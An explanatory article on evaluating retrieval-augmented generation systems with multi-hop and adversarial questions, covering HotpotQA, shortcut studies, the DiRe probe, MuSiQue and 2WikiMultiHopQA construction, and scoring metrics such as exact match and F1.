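# Generating multi-hop and adversarial questions to test retrieval-augmented systems

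## Retrieval-augmented systems and the questions used to test them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer from the results. This lets the model use material that was not in its training data, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. Developers have built RAG systems for many uses, including medicine, law, finance and general question answering.

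A retrieval-augmented system can fail when the search misses the right document or when the model misreads a document the search found. In both cases, the user may still get a fluent answer. Simple factual questions catch only some of these failures, so researchers use harder ones. Multi-hop questions require evidence from two or more places, and adversarial questions are written or chosen to expose a weakness. Writing these questions by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to write them.

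### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each, which the system stores and retrieves whole. A neural network converted each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that a question and a passage that answers it get similar lists. This happens once, before anyone asks a question.

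When a question arrives, a second network embeds it. The retriever, the part of the system that selects documents, scores each chunk by the inner product of its embedding and the question's embedding (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries) and returns the k chunks with the highest scores. Lewis and colleagues set k to 5 or 10 in training. The generator, a language model, receives the question and these chunks and writes the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system gave the expected answer 44.5% of the time. The best closed-book model in the comparison, which answered without documents, scored 36.6%.

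*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, finds the same stages in current systems, though many now combine embeddings with older keyword scoring, which works better for rare names and identifiers.

For the question "Who directed *Cast Away*?", some chunk probably contains the film's title and the word "directed", both of which are in the question, along with the name Robert Zemeckis. The retriever ranks that chunk near the top, and the generator only has to copy the name.

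*HopWeaver* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for generating questions, gives a harder version: "Who directed the film in which Tom Hanks plays Chuck Noland?" Suppose the collection has one document about Hanks, which mentions the role and the film, and another about the film, which names the director but not the role. The retriever finds the document about Hanks easily because it shares two names with the question. The document about the film shares little more than the words "film" and "directed", which also appear in thousands of other documents. The question doesn't name the film, *Cast Away*, which is the bridge entity that links the two pieces of evidence. Each reasoning step that needs its own piece of evidence is a hop, and this question has two.

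Whether a question is multi-hop depends on the documents in the collection. If the collection also has a page that gives both cast and director, as an encyclopaedia article on a film usually does, one document is enough and the same question becomes single-hop. Shen and colleagues rule this out by defining a bridge question as one where no single document directly connects the two ends of the chain.

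### Bridge and comparison questions

The Chuck Noland question is a bridge question. The other common kind is the comparison question, such as "Who has won more Best Actor Oscars, Tom Hanks or Leonardo DiCaprio?" Answering it also requires two facts, but the question names both people, so a retriever can look for both at once.

Brehme and Jatowt (2026), in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, sort questions by whether retrieval is parallel or sequential. Retrieval is parallel when the question already contains every name the search needs, as in comparison questions and what they call intersection questions ("Which actor appeared in both *Inception* and *Interstellar*?"). Retrieval is sequential when the system has to find one thing before it can search for the next. For example, to name the capital of the country where someone was born, it must first find the country.

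A system that searches only once has to find everything from the wording of the question. This suits parallel retrieval, but success at sequential retrieval then depends largely on luck. Many current systems search repeatedly. An iterative system uses text from one round as the query for the next. In an agentic system, the language model decides during the task whether to search, what to search for, and when to stop. Either could find *Cast Away* in the first round and then search for its director. The extra rounds take time. Tang and colleagues cite timings from Adaptive-RAG, a system that chooses between no retrieval, which took 0.35 seconds, one search, which took 3.08, and several searches, which took 27.18. Repeated searching also needs a stopping rule, and a bad rule can end the search one hop early.

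The terms "bridge question" and "comparison question" come from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a set of 112,779 questions about Wikipedia that crowd workers wrote and that developers of RAG systems still use. Yang and colleagues extracted the hyperlinks from the opening paragraphs of articles and used them to find bridge entities. For example, the paragraph on the band Radiohead links to Thom Yorke, whose article gives his date of birth, so a worker could ask when the singer of Radiohead was born. For comparison questions, they drew pairs from 42 hand-made lists of similar things. They included yes/no questions because some comparison questions can be answered from a single article. "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" needs only the article on Iron Maiden, but asking whether both bands come from the same country needs both articles.

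Not all bridge questions are sequential. When Yang and colleagues classified 100 of their harder questions, 42 required the reader to identify a bridge entity first and 27 were comparisons. Another 15 asked for something with several properties, such as the former Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra". Workers wrote those from linked paragraphs too, but a retriever can search for each property directly. Yang and colleagues judged a further 6 answerable from one paragraph, a flaw that later work found to be more widespread.

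### What a test item contains, and how to score it

A full test item has a question, an answer key, gold evidence and usually some distractors. The answer key is the answer that the test counts as correct. The gold evidence consists of the documents or chunks that the test lists as necessary. Distractors are documents that resemble the evidence but don't support the answer. For the Chuck Noland question, the key is "Robert Zemeckis", the gold evidence is the document on Hanks and the document on the film, and pages about other Hanks films would make good distractors.

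HotpotQA has two settings. In the distractor setting, the system receives two gold paragraphs and eight others retrieved by a keyword search using the question as the query. In the full-wiki setting, it receives no paragraphs and must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them.

*SQuAD* (2016), an earlier set of questions that each concern a single passage, supplied the two usual scores for short answers. Both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to the key and 0 otherwise. F1 measures shared words: with precision P, the share of the answer's words that are in the key, and recall R, the share of the key's words that are in the answer, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). For the key "Robert Zemeckis" this gives:

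| Answer | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Zemeckis | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The director Robert Zemeckis | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Robert Redford | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Cast Away was directed by Robert Zemeckis | 0 | 2/7 | 1 | 0.44 |

An answer naming the wrong man scores higher than a correct full sentence. Such scoring errors also occur with real model answers. When Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the gold evidence for 100 bridge questions, 49 of its answers failed exact match, but 18 of those were correct and only worded differently. Many evaluations now use an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers by meaning, but these judges also make errors.

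Retrievers need a separate score. Recall at k is the share of the gold evidence that appears among the first k results. If the retriever returns the page on Hanks in its top five but not the page on *Cast Away*, recall at 5 is 0.5, and the generator may be unable to answer. Average recall doesn't show how often this happens. In tests by Shen and colleagues, a keyword retriever reached an average recall at 5 of 0.615 on questions with two gold documents each, which is consistent with finding both documents for anywhere from 23% to 61.5% of the questions.

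HotpotQA gave an early measure of how much harder retrieval is when one search depends on the result of another. When the baseline system of Yang and colleagues moved from the distractor setting to full-wiki, its F1 (out of 100) fell from 59 to 30 on bridge questions, but only from 55 to 51 on comparison questions. Its retriever searched once, by keywords. The gap persists in newer work: on questions generated by HopWeaver, a standard RAG system scored 32 on bridge questions and 42 on comparisons. Retrieval is probably not the whole explanation now, since GPT-4o scored 65 on bridge questions and 94 on comparisons even when given the gold evidence. Comparisons are also easier to guess, because a random choice between two candidates is right half the time. With no documents at all, GPT-4o got 69% of the comparisons exactly right.

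When the gold evidence is recorded, a tester can also identify where a failure happened. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) does this for several systems on 51 questions. The system that relied on embeddings alone failed on 38. In 13 cases the evidence never reached the language model, in 11 the system declined a question that had an answer, and in 14 it gave an unsupported answer. Better search might fix the first 13, but the other 25 require a closer look at what the model did with the text it received.

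### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for tests made in quite different ways, and a score means little until one knows which was used.

Some tests target a weakness that the tester already suspects. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) suspected that models matched words instead of reading, so they added a distracting sentence to each passage and left the question and its correct answer unchanged. Average F1 across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Models trained on similar examples were harder to fool, so the result is better evidence about the sixteen tested than about machine reading in general. Brehme and Jatowt's composition questions are a current example of the same approach, since they target systems that search only once.

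Other tests collect whatever questions a system gets wrong, whether or not anyone can explain why. For *Beat the AI* (2020), people with a model in the loop tried to write questions it would fail, producing 36,000 questions across three models of increasing strength. HotpotQA also selected its test questions partly this way. It moved the 60% of multi-hop questions that a baseline model answered confidently into the training data and drew the test questions from the rest. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) automated the search for failures. It generated documents and questions, ran 72,000 tests on 24 combinations of language model and embedding model, and flagged 21,633 failures. Its automatic grader had a precision of 80.6%, so roughly one in five flagged failures was a false alarm.

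Choosing questions because a system fails them has two known weaknesses. The system may fail because the question is flawed. For example, "What is a capital of Georgia?" has two right answers, Atlanta and Tbilisi. A set chosen against one model also goes out of date. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, therefore count a question as adversarial only if skilled people tend to answer it correctly where skilled models do not, and they lower its score when experts disagree. By that measure, Bamboogle, a set of two-hop questions meant to be hard for models, had been easier for models than for people since 2022. The newest models in the study are from the GPT-4 generation, so such sets are presumably even more out of date now.

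In the remaining usage, the system should decline to answer. For *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), crowd workers wrote 53,775 questions that a given paragraph could not answer. Each question had to be relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it, but names the Bald Eagle Protection Act in the same sentence. The question is what the treaty was called. On these questions, declining scores 1 and any other response scores 0. On the whole set, which also includes answerable questions, the best model of the time reached an F1 of 66, compared with 89.5 for people and 49 for a program that always declined.

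In a RAG system, a question is unanswerable only if the whole collection lacks the answer, not just one paragraph. *Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (2025) combines unanswerability with multi-hop structure in 3,048 generated questions. Tests of this kind also need answerable questions, to show whether a system declines too often. In *Beyond Top-K*, the embedding-based system answered four of five unanswerable questions, while an agentic system declined all five. The agentic system also declined eight answerable questions, so its result on the unanswerable ones may only reflect a general tendency to decline. Five questions are too few to support much more than that.

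All of these adversarial questions leave the document collection unchanged. Planting false documents in the collection is different because it attacks the system's sources. In that kind of attack, the question can be ordinary, and the fault being studied is the system's trust in a false document.

### Why private collections need their own tests

HotpotQA and its successors cover Wikipedia. A hospital or law firm that runs RAG over its own files learns little from a Wikipedia score, because its documents differ in vocabulary, length and how facts are spread across them. Tang and colleagues add that the public collections are older than the models now tested on them, so part of every score reflects memory. When no retrieved document contained the answer, the 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues still answered 11.8% of Natural Questions correctly. GPT-4o, with no documents, got 29% of HopWeaver's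 bridge questions exactly right. A model that has never seen a firm's files can answer far fewer questions about them from memory.

Outsiders can't write test questions for a private collection, and the experts inside are expensive. Generating the questions costs much less. Shen and colleagues put the cost of 1,000 multi-hop questions at about $7.90 in model fees, including checks and retries. Brehme and Jatowt designed their method for owners of private collections, and it works directly on the database that the RAG system already searches. However, they tested it on the Wikipedia text behind two public test sets, where human raters judged 91% and 85% of the sampled questions to be multi-hop. Any rate for contracts or patient records is still an inference from those results.

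## Shortcuts that let a system skip a hop

A system may need only one hop to answer a question written to require two. People usually judge a question by its wording, but the system also has documents, which may offer a shorter route to the answer.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, give an example from HotpotQA. The question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat is protected by the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala. A system is meant to learn from the paragraph on the reserve that the animal is the bonobo, then find the former name, pygmy chimpanzee, in the paragraph on the bonobo. However, HotpotQA's distractor setting supplies only ten paragraphs, and only one of them is about an animal, so a system can copy the former name from that paragraph without learning anything about the reserve.

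### One paragraph is often enough

To find out how often this works, Min and colleagues built a system that could not combine paragraphs. It used BERT, a language model from 2018, to read the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, it proposed an answer and scored how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then kept the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. In the distractor setting, it reached an F1 of 67.1 out of 100, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the public leaderboard in March 2019.

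People can take the same shortcut. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with all ten paragraphs, and the students reached an F1 of 87.4. A different group saw all but the gold paragraph that led to the answer and still reached 82.1.

Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 had weak distractors, as in the bonobo case, where only one paragraph contained the right type of answer. In 26, part of the question was redundant. For example, one question describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures as an American industrialist known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder, so a system can ignore the description. Another 8 were ordinary single-hop questions, and the last 4 had wrong or ambiguous answer keys. A larger collection might fix the questions with weak distractors,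 since Wikipedia has many animals with former names, but it wouldn't fix the redundant ones.

A system often needs little more than the type of answer to answer a question correctly. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting at the question word, their system's F1 fell only to 52.1. The bonobo question would become "What is the former name".

Comparison questions were harder for the single-paragraph system. On those that require both facts, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, it scored 54.5, close to chance. But 17% of comparison questions needed only one article. One example is "Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers?" If Roth was not from England, the answer has to be Childers.

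Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence separately and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked the right sentence for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. One question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended bridge is the Oberoi Group, but the sentence with the answer, Delhi, also contains "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find it by matching words. Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, so 57.2% probably overstates how many questions such a model could answer.

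Chen and Durrett also tested systems that choose from a list of answers. On WikiHop, a multiple-choice set of multi-hop questions, a model that saw the question and the options but no documents got 59.7% right. The best system in their comparison, which read the documents, got 64.8%. When they turned HotpotQA into a test with ten options, the model without documents got 68.0%, and two models that read the documents got 68.8% and 70.0%. Chen and Durrett drew the wrong options at random, so many were probably easy to rule out. Still, a short list of possible answers makes guessing much easier, and yes/no questions have only two.

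Harder distractors make the shortcut less effective, but a system retrained on them regains most of the lost F1. Min and colleagues chose new distractors that their own system rated as likely to contain the answer, and its F1 dropped from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining on such distractors raised it to 60.1. When they also required the distractors to match the gold paragraphs in type (a person for a person, for example), F1 fell to 40.7, and retraining raised it to 58.4. Adding many more paragraphs didn't remove the shortcut either. Given the two gold paragraphs and 500 others from a keyword search, the original system still scored 53.1.

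The collection behind a RAG system usually holds far more than 500 paragraphs, which should make guessing by answer type harder. A small private collection may be closer to HotpotQA's ten paragraphs. For example, if a firm has only one contract with a penalty clause, a system can answer a question about the penalty in "the contract signed by the supplier of the Leeds office" without identifying the supplier.

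*Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* finds the same problem in tests based on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things rather than as text. The queries are supposed to require predicting several missing links, but a system can find most of the answers by predicting just one.

### Disconnected reasoning

The 2019 studies showed that a system built to skip hops could score well, but they did not establish how much ordinary systems, which could combine paragraphs, relied on the same shortcuts. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) developed a way to measure this.

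In their example, the question is which country gained independence when the Cold War started. One gold fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and the other dates India's independence to the same year. A system should take the year from the first fact and use it to find the country. But if India is the only country in the supplied text with a date of independence, a system can match "country" and "independence" to the fact about India, and "Cold War" to the fact about the Cold War. It then gives the right answer and lists the right evidence without comparing the two dates. It would have answered "India" even if the text had dated the start of the Cold War to 1950.

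Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning: the system reaches the right answer from separate pieces of evidence without using one to interpret another. Their formal definition, the DiRe condition, depends on what the system does when part of the evidence is missing. Let Q be the question, C the supplied facts, and F the gold facts within C. Split F into two parts, A and B, so that each part has at least one fact and no fact is in both. The system M now answers Q twice, once with A removed from C and once with B removed. M meets the DiRe condition on Q if, for at least one split,

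combine( M(Q, C − A), M(Q, C − B) ) = the correct output

The combining step has to be too simple to do any reasoning itself. It keeps whichever of M's two answers has the higher confidence, and it merges the two lists of evidence.

Two gold facts can be split in only one way, so the DiRe probe, the test based on this condition, turns each question into a pair. In the example, the system first gets the text without the Cold War fact. If it still answers "India" with high confidence, it has not used the date in that fact. It then gets the text without the fact about India, and has to pick something else or give up. If it is less confident this time, the combined answer is "India", and the probe counts the question as solved by disconnected reasoning.

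Longer chains have more splits. Each of n facts can go into A or B, which makes 2^n arrangements. Two of these leave one part empty, and swapping A and B gives the same split, so the number of splits is (2^n − 2) / 2 = 2^(n−1) − 1, or three for three facts and seven for four. The probe tries all of them because a system may connect some facts and not others. If it connects the first two of three facts but finds the third independently, only the split that keeps the first two together will reveal this. A question's probe score is the best result from any split.

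Trivedi and colleagues estimated how much of a system's score comes from disconnected reasoning by taking the lower of its normal score and its probe score on each question, then averaging. XLNet, a strong language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Only 17.5 points came from combining facts, and the other 54.4 came from disconnected reasoning. A much simpler neural network with an F1 of 60.2 got roughly as many points from combining facts, so most of XLNet's 11.7-point lead came from disconnected reasoning.

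Asking a system to list its evidence doesn't prevent it from skipping a hop. XLNet, trained on the probe's versions of the questions, identified the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2, although it never saw both together.

Guo, Gong and Lai (2022) later ran the probe on four systems in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*. Their version of XLNet scored 76.2 normally and 50.3 on the probe. All four systems kept between 62% and 66% of their answer F1, somewhat less than the 76% implied by the 2020 figures but still most of the score.

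### Testing whether the system notices missing evidence

Nothing in this disconnected reasoning would make a system change its answer when a gold fact is removed. Without the Cold War fact, the system still picks India and uses the next best match, such as a fact about a war that began in 1950, as its second piece of evidence.

Trivedi and colleagues used this to design a harder test, the contrastive support sufficiency test. For a question with two gold paragraphs, the system gets three versions of the text. Two of them each lack a different gold paragraph. The third has both but lacks an irrelevant paragraph, so that all three contain the same number of paragraphs. The system has to label each version as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question. If all three labels are right, it gets its usual score for the version with both gold paragraphs. Otherwise it gets 0, so a system that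 gives every version the same label always scores 0.

To measure how well disconnected reasoning could score, they trained XLNet to use it. Without seeing both gold paragraphs together, the model reached an answer F1 of 59.8 on the original HotpotQA and 40.7 under the sufficiency test. On a stricter score that also required the right supporting sentences, disconnected reasoning could still score 36 points under the sufficiency test, 47 under an earlier method that added misleading paragraphs, and 33 under the two methods combined.

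The test is fair only if removing a gold paragraph makes the text insufficient to answer the question. Trivedi and colleagues had crowd workers check 115 irrelevant paragraphs and found that 2 could replace a gold paragraph. They estimated that such substitutes would lower a person's exact-match score by about 6 points, while the models lost about 18.

Owners of a RAG system could run a similar test by hiding one gold document from the retriever and checking whether the system declines to answer. They would have to search more carefully for other documents that state the hidden fact, because a large collection is more likely than a set of ten paragraphs to repeat it.

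### Answering from memory

XLNet and its contemporaries mostly had to find answers in the text they received. Current language models can also skip a hop by using what they remember from training, which is a great deal. Shen and colleagues' closed-book results for GPT-4o are one sign of this. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) reports a comparison on MuSiQue, a dataset whose makers filtered out many questions open to disconnected reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, got 14.65% right with no documents, almost half the 30.15% it got right with five retrieved chunks.

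Memory also changes what a DiRe score means. If the Cold War fact is missing, a current model has probably still memorized that the Cold War began around 1947, and can use the date to choose India. The probe counts this as disconnected reasoning, even though the model has connected a fact from memory with one from the text. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledged that their probe wrongly penalizes this. The flaw may have been minor in 2020, but when a current model answers questions about well-known history, memory could account for much of the probe score.

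If the test is meant to check that a question forces the retriever to find every document, a remembered hop is as bad as a guessed one, and the probe should flag both. But a tester who wants to measure a model's reasoning has to tell them apart. Running the questions closed-book, with no documents, helps, but it finds only those for which the model remembers enough to answer. It misses questions where the model remembers one hop and reads the other.

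Using recent documents reduces the problem for a while. Tang and Yang (2024) based the questions in *MultiHop-RAG* on news articles published between September 26 and December 26, 2023, after the training cutoffs of several widely used models. Training data for newer models may well include those articles or later accounts of the same events.

The 3,048 generated questions mentioned earlier, called CRUMQs, come from *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Some of the evidence behind them is from newer articles. Liu and colleagues posed the questions to RAG systems whose collections lacked at least part of the necessary evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave the expected answer 19% of the time, GPT-5 18% and GPT-4o 12%. On questions from an earlier method, UAEval4RAG, the same models reached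 39%, 33% and 26%. Liu and colleagues attribute these correct answers to memory, but some may have come from the collections, which contained part of the evidence for many CRUMQs.

### Comparing MultiHop-RAG with CRUMQs

Liu and colleagues also ran the DiRe probe on both sets, using four models that ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered the questions with all the evidence and then answered the probe's versions. Liu and colleagues define a set's cheatability as the average F1 on the probe divided by the average F1 with all the evidence. Cheatability was as high as 96.7% for MultiHop-RAG and at most 23.6% for an equal number of CRUMQs. The highest answer scores with all the evidence were 84.4 for MultiHop-RAG and 31.9 for CRUMQs.

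By Liu and colleagues' own formula, the 96.7% is the share of the model's score that remains on the probe, although they describe it as the share of MultiHop-RAG questions that disconnected reasoning can answer. If the same model produced both of the top figures for MultiHop-RAG, its probe score was about 82 (0.967 × 84.4). The ratio also includes credit for questions the model got right on the probe but wrong with all the evidence. Trivedi and colleagues had excluded these by taking the lower of the two scores for each question.

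A large part of that 82 could be luck. MultiHop-RAG has 2,556 questions, of which 856 are comparisons, typically with "yes" or "no" as the answer. Another 583 are temporal questions, with answers such as "yes", "no", "before" or "after". These two groups make up 56.3% of the set, and a coin toss would get about half of them right. The probe can also give a guesser several tosses, because it keeps the best result from all the splits:

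| Pieces of gold evidence | Questions in MultiHop-RAG | Splits | Chance that at least one coin toss is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,078 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 779 | 3 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 398 | 7 | 99.2% |

The chance averages 72% over these questions. This assumes the guesses for different splits are independent, and that comparison and temporal questions need as many pieces of evidence as the rest. A model that always guessed "yes" would gain nothing from extra splits and stay near 50% if the answer keys were balanced.

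The other 816 answerable questions, which Tang and Yang call inference questions, each have a name as the answer, and one article may be enough to find it. For example, one question asks which platform features in three articles: one on AI copies of singers' voices, one on "reaction" content, and one on the app young people use most overnight. The answer is YouTube, and a system could probably find it from any one of the three articles. Min and colleagues found the same redundancy in HotpotQA.

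A model that answered every inference question from a single article and guessed on all the comparison and temporal questions would score between 68 and 82 on the answerable questions, depending on how much the extra splits helped. Liu and colleagues' figures imply a probe score at the top of that range. Redundant evidence and guessing could therefore explain nearly all of MultiHop-RAG's cheatability, even if the model recalled none of the answers from memory.

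But real models don't always guess. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025), a standard RAG system correctly answered 92.2% of the inference questions and 57.6% of the comparison questions, but only 30.7% of the temporal questions. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so the system probably declined often or made some mistake consistently. A model that declines when evidence is missing would do worse on the probe than the calculation suggests. Separate ratios for each question type, alongside closed-book scores, would give a much better estimate of how much luck contributes.

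The remaining 301 questions in MultiHop-RAG have no answer in the collection, so they have no gold evidence to remove. Liu and colleagues used the set unchanged. If their averages include these questions, a model that correctly declines to answer them gets the same score on them with and without the probe, which pushes the ratio towards 100%.

The main difficulty with the ratio for CRUMQs is its low starting score. If the top figures again belong to the same model, it kept about 7.5 of its 31.9 points on the probe. About 24 points would then have depended on having all the evidence, compared with about 3 for MultiHop-RAG. By this rough measure, CRUMQs are much better at testing whether a model combines evidence.

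But even the best model scored only 32 out of 100 when it had everything it needed. Some questions may be hard, some answer keys may be wrong, and some correct answers may have lost points because they used different words from the key. We can't tell from the ratio which of these explanations is right. If a third of the answer keys were wrong, for instance, both scores would fall by about a third and the ratio would hardly change. A low starting score also makes the ratio less stable. Three more points on the probe would raise the ratio by 9 percentage points for CRUMQs, but by less than 4 for MultiHop-RAG.

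The two sets also differ in the age of their articles and in the kinds of answer they require. The fall from 96.7% to 23.6% may therefore be due as much to the model recalling fewer answers and guessing correctly less often as to questions that truly link their evidence. To test this, one could write new questions by Tang and Yang's method from equally recent articles, leave out those with only two possible answers, and run the probe again.

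## Composing multi-hop questions from single-hop questions

A test writer can try to keep shortcuts out of a test while building it, instead of measuring them afterward. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) did this in *MuSiQue* by joining single-hop questions that other researchers had already published with answers and evidence. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) combine into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Because the two single-hop questions exist separately, a program can check whether the second is answerable without the first before anyone writes the combined question.

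### When a shortcut pays

Suppose a model gets each step of a k-hop question right with probability p, independently of the other steps. It then gets all k steps right with probability at most p^k. It could instead skip to the last step and guess, which succeeds with probability r regardless of the number of hops. If p is 0.8, working through the steps succeeds at most 64% of the time for two hops, 51% for three and 41% for four. Guessing with r = 0.5 is worse for two hops, about equal for three and better for four. So if the last step is easy to guess, adding hops favors guessing over working through the steps.

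Trivedi and colleagues therefore wanted questions for which r is below p^k. They treat a question as a graph of sub-questions, with an arrow from q_j to q_i if q_i contains a_j, the answer to q_j. C is the set of paragraphs supplied with the question, and M is a strong question-answering model. The question meets the MuSiQue condition if

M(q_i with a_j masked, C) ≠ a_i for every arrow q_j → q_i, and

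M(q_i, no paragraphs) ≠ a_i for every sub-question q_i.

The first line requires the model to fail on "Who succeeded ____?", which is likely only if the paragraphs mention several successions. The second line rules out sub-questions that the model can answer from memory. HotpotQA's bonobo question would probably not meet the first line's requirement, because only one of its paragraphs is about an animal.

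### The eight steps

Trivedi and colleagues started with five sets of single-hop questions based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. A faulty single-hop question spoils every longer question that contains it, so they cleaned the sets first. They dropped a question if none of five trained models gave an answer that shared a word with the labeled answer, because the labeled answer was then probably wrong. They also dropped questions if the accompanying paragraph didn't contain the answer or had under 20 or over 300 words.

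Next, they looked for pairs in which the first answer is a named entity that also appears in the second question. The two questions had to have different gold paragraphs, and the second answer could not appear in the first question. Since one name can refer to several things, they kept a pair only if three automatic checks indicated that both mentions referred to the same entity. A tagger had to give both mentions the same entity type, a Wikipedia search had to return the same top result for both, and a model that links names to Wikipedia articles had to link both to the same article.

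The third step was a filter based on the MuSiQue condition. Two copies of Longformer, a 2020 language model that can read long inputs, tried to answer the first question of each pair without a paragraph. Trivedi and colleagues kept the question if the average F1 was below 0.5. For the second question, they masked the linking name and supplied the gold paragraph with nine distractors. They kept this question if the average answer F1 was at most 0.25, or if it was at most 0.75 and the models did not always identify the gold paragraph. They chose these thresholds by reading sample predictions. The filter kept 74.5% of first questions and 26.5% of second questions.

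The remaining pairs can form longer questions, because the second question of one pair may be the first of another. The fourth step built questions in six shapes:

| Hops | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 → 2 | First president of Namibia (Sam Nujoma) → his successor (Hifikepunye Pohamba) |
| 3 | 1 → 2 → 3 | Where Billy Giles died (Belfast) → part of the UK (Northern Ireland) → its currency (pound sterling) |
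| 3 | 1 and 2 → 3 | Source of the word "McDonaldization" (McDonald's) and country of Horndean (England) → first opening there (1974) |
| 4 | 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 | Who brought Louis XVI style to court (Marie Antoinette) → her mother (Maria Theresa) → where she died (Vienna) → when Napoleon occupied it (1805) |
| 4 | 1 and 2 → 3 → 4 | Aruba's continent (South America) and Prazeres's country (Portugal) → colony (Brazil) → Germans living there (5 million) |
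| 4 | 1 → 2, then 2 and 3 → 4 | Philipsburg's territory (Saint Martin) → its region (Caribbean), and captors of Malakoff (French) → their arrival there (1625) |

To keep the set varied, they used each bridge entity in at most 25 questions and each single-hop question in at most 100.

Fifth, they divided the questions into training, validation and test sets. No single-hop question, answer or gold paragraph from the training set appears in the other two, so a model can't score well by memorizing the training data.

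In the sixth step, Trivedi and colleagues gave each question 20 paragraphs, including the gold ones. To find distractors, they used the sub-questions as search queries, with the intermediate answers deleted. They searched only the gold paragraphs of other single-hop questions, so that the question's own gold paragraphs would not stand out by their style or subject.

People first took part at the seventh step, when 17 crowd workers, chosen from 100 candidates, checked that each link referred to a single entity and then combined the sub-questions into one natural question. They rejected 8% of the pairs. The writing cost about $11,000 for 24,814 questions, or roughly $440 per 1,000, compared with $7.90 for HopWeaver's automatic method. Of these 24,814 questions, 16,899 have two hops, 5,910 have three and 2,005 have four.

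In the eighth step, Trivedi and colleagues gave every question an unanswerable version with the same wording. They picked one of its sub-questions at random and rebuilt the set of 20 paragraphs so that none contained that sub-question's answer. As in their earlier sufficiency test, a model scores only if it labels both versions correctly, but the earlier test did not exclude every other paragraph containing the missing answer. One of the researchers checked 50 items from this larger set, MuSiQue-Full, and agreed with the label on 45.

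### Composing from a knowledge base

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses a program to compose questions instead of paying people to write each one. Its dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, has 192,606 questions and combines summaries of Wikipedia articles with Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Abraham Lincoln, mother, Nancy Hanks Lincoln). The program picks an entity, follows two relations and fills in a handmade template. For example, it can go from *La La Land* to the film's distributor, Summit Entertainment, and then to that company's founder, Bernd Eichinger. The first article must mention the bridge entity (here, Summit Entertainment) but not the answer, and the second must mention the answer.

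Ho and colleagues also used 28 logical rules that combine two relations into one, such as

mother(a, b) and father(b, c) ⇒ maternal grandfather(a, c).

In 2WikiMultihopQA, a rule that combines "mother" and "father" into "maternal grandfather" produces the question "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?", which sounds natural and doesn't reveal that answering it takes two steps. Only 7,478 of the dataset's questions are of this kind, partly because many other candidates might have had several correct answers. Another 86,979 chain two relations that no rule combines, and 57,989 are comparisons. The remaining 40,160 combine a bridge with a comparison, for example by asking which of two films has the older director.

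The program checks that the article contains the right name, but not that it states the right relation. For example, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's husband, but the sentence the program chose as evidence says only that she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation. Ho and colleagues found such mismatches in 8 of 100 sampled questions.

### Scores in 2022 and now

Trivedi and colleagues trained models on about 20,000 questions from each of three sets and tested people on 125 from each. The answer F1 scores, out of 100, were:

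| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that sees the paragraphs but no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model that sees the question but no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
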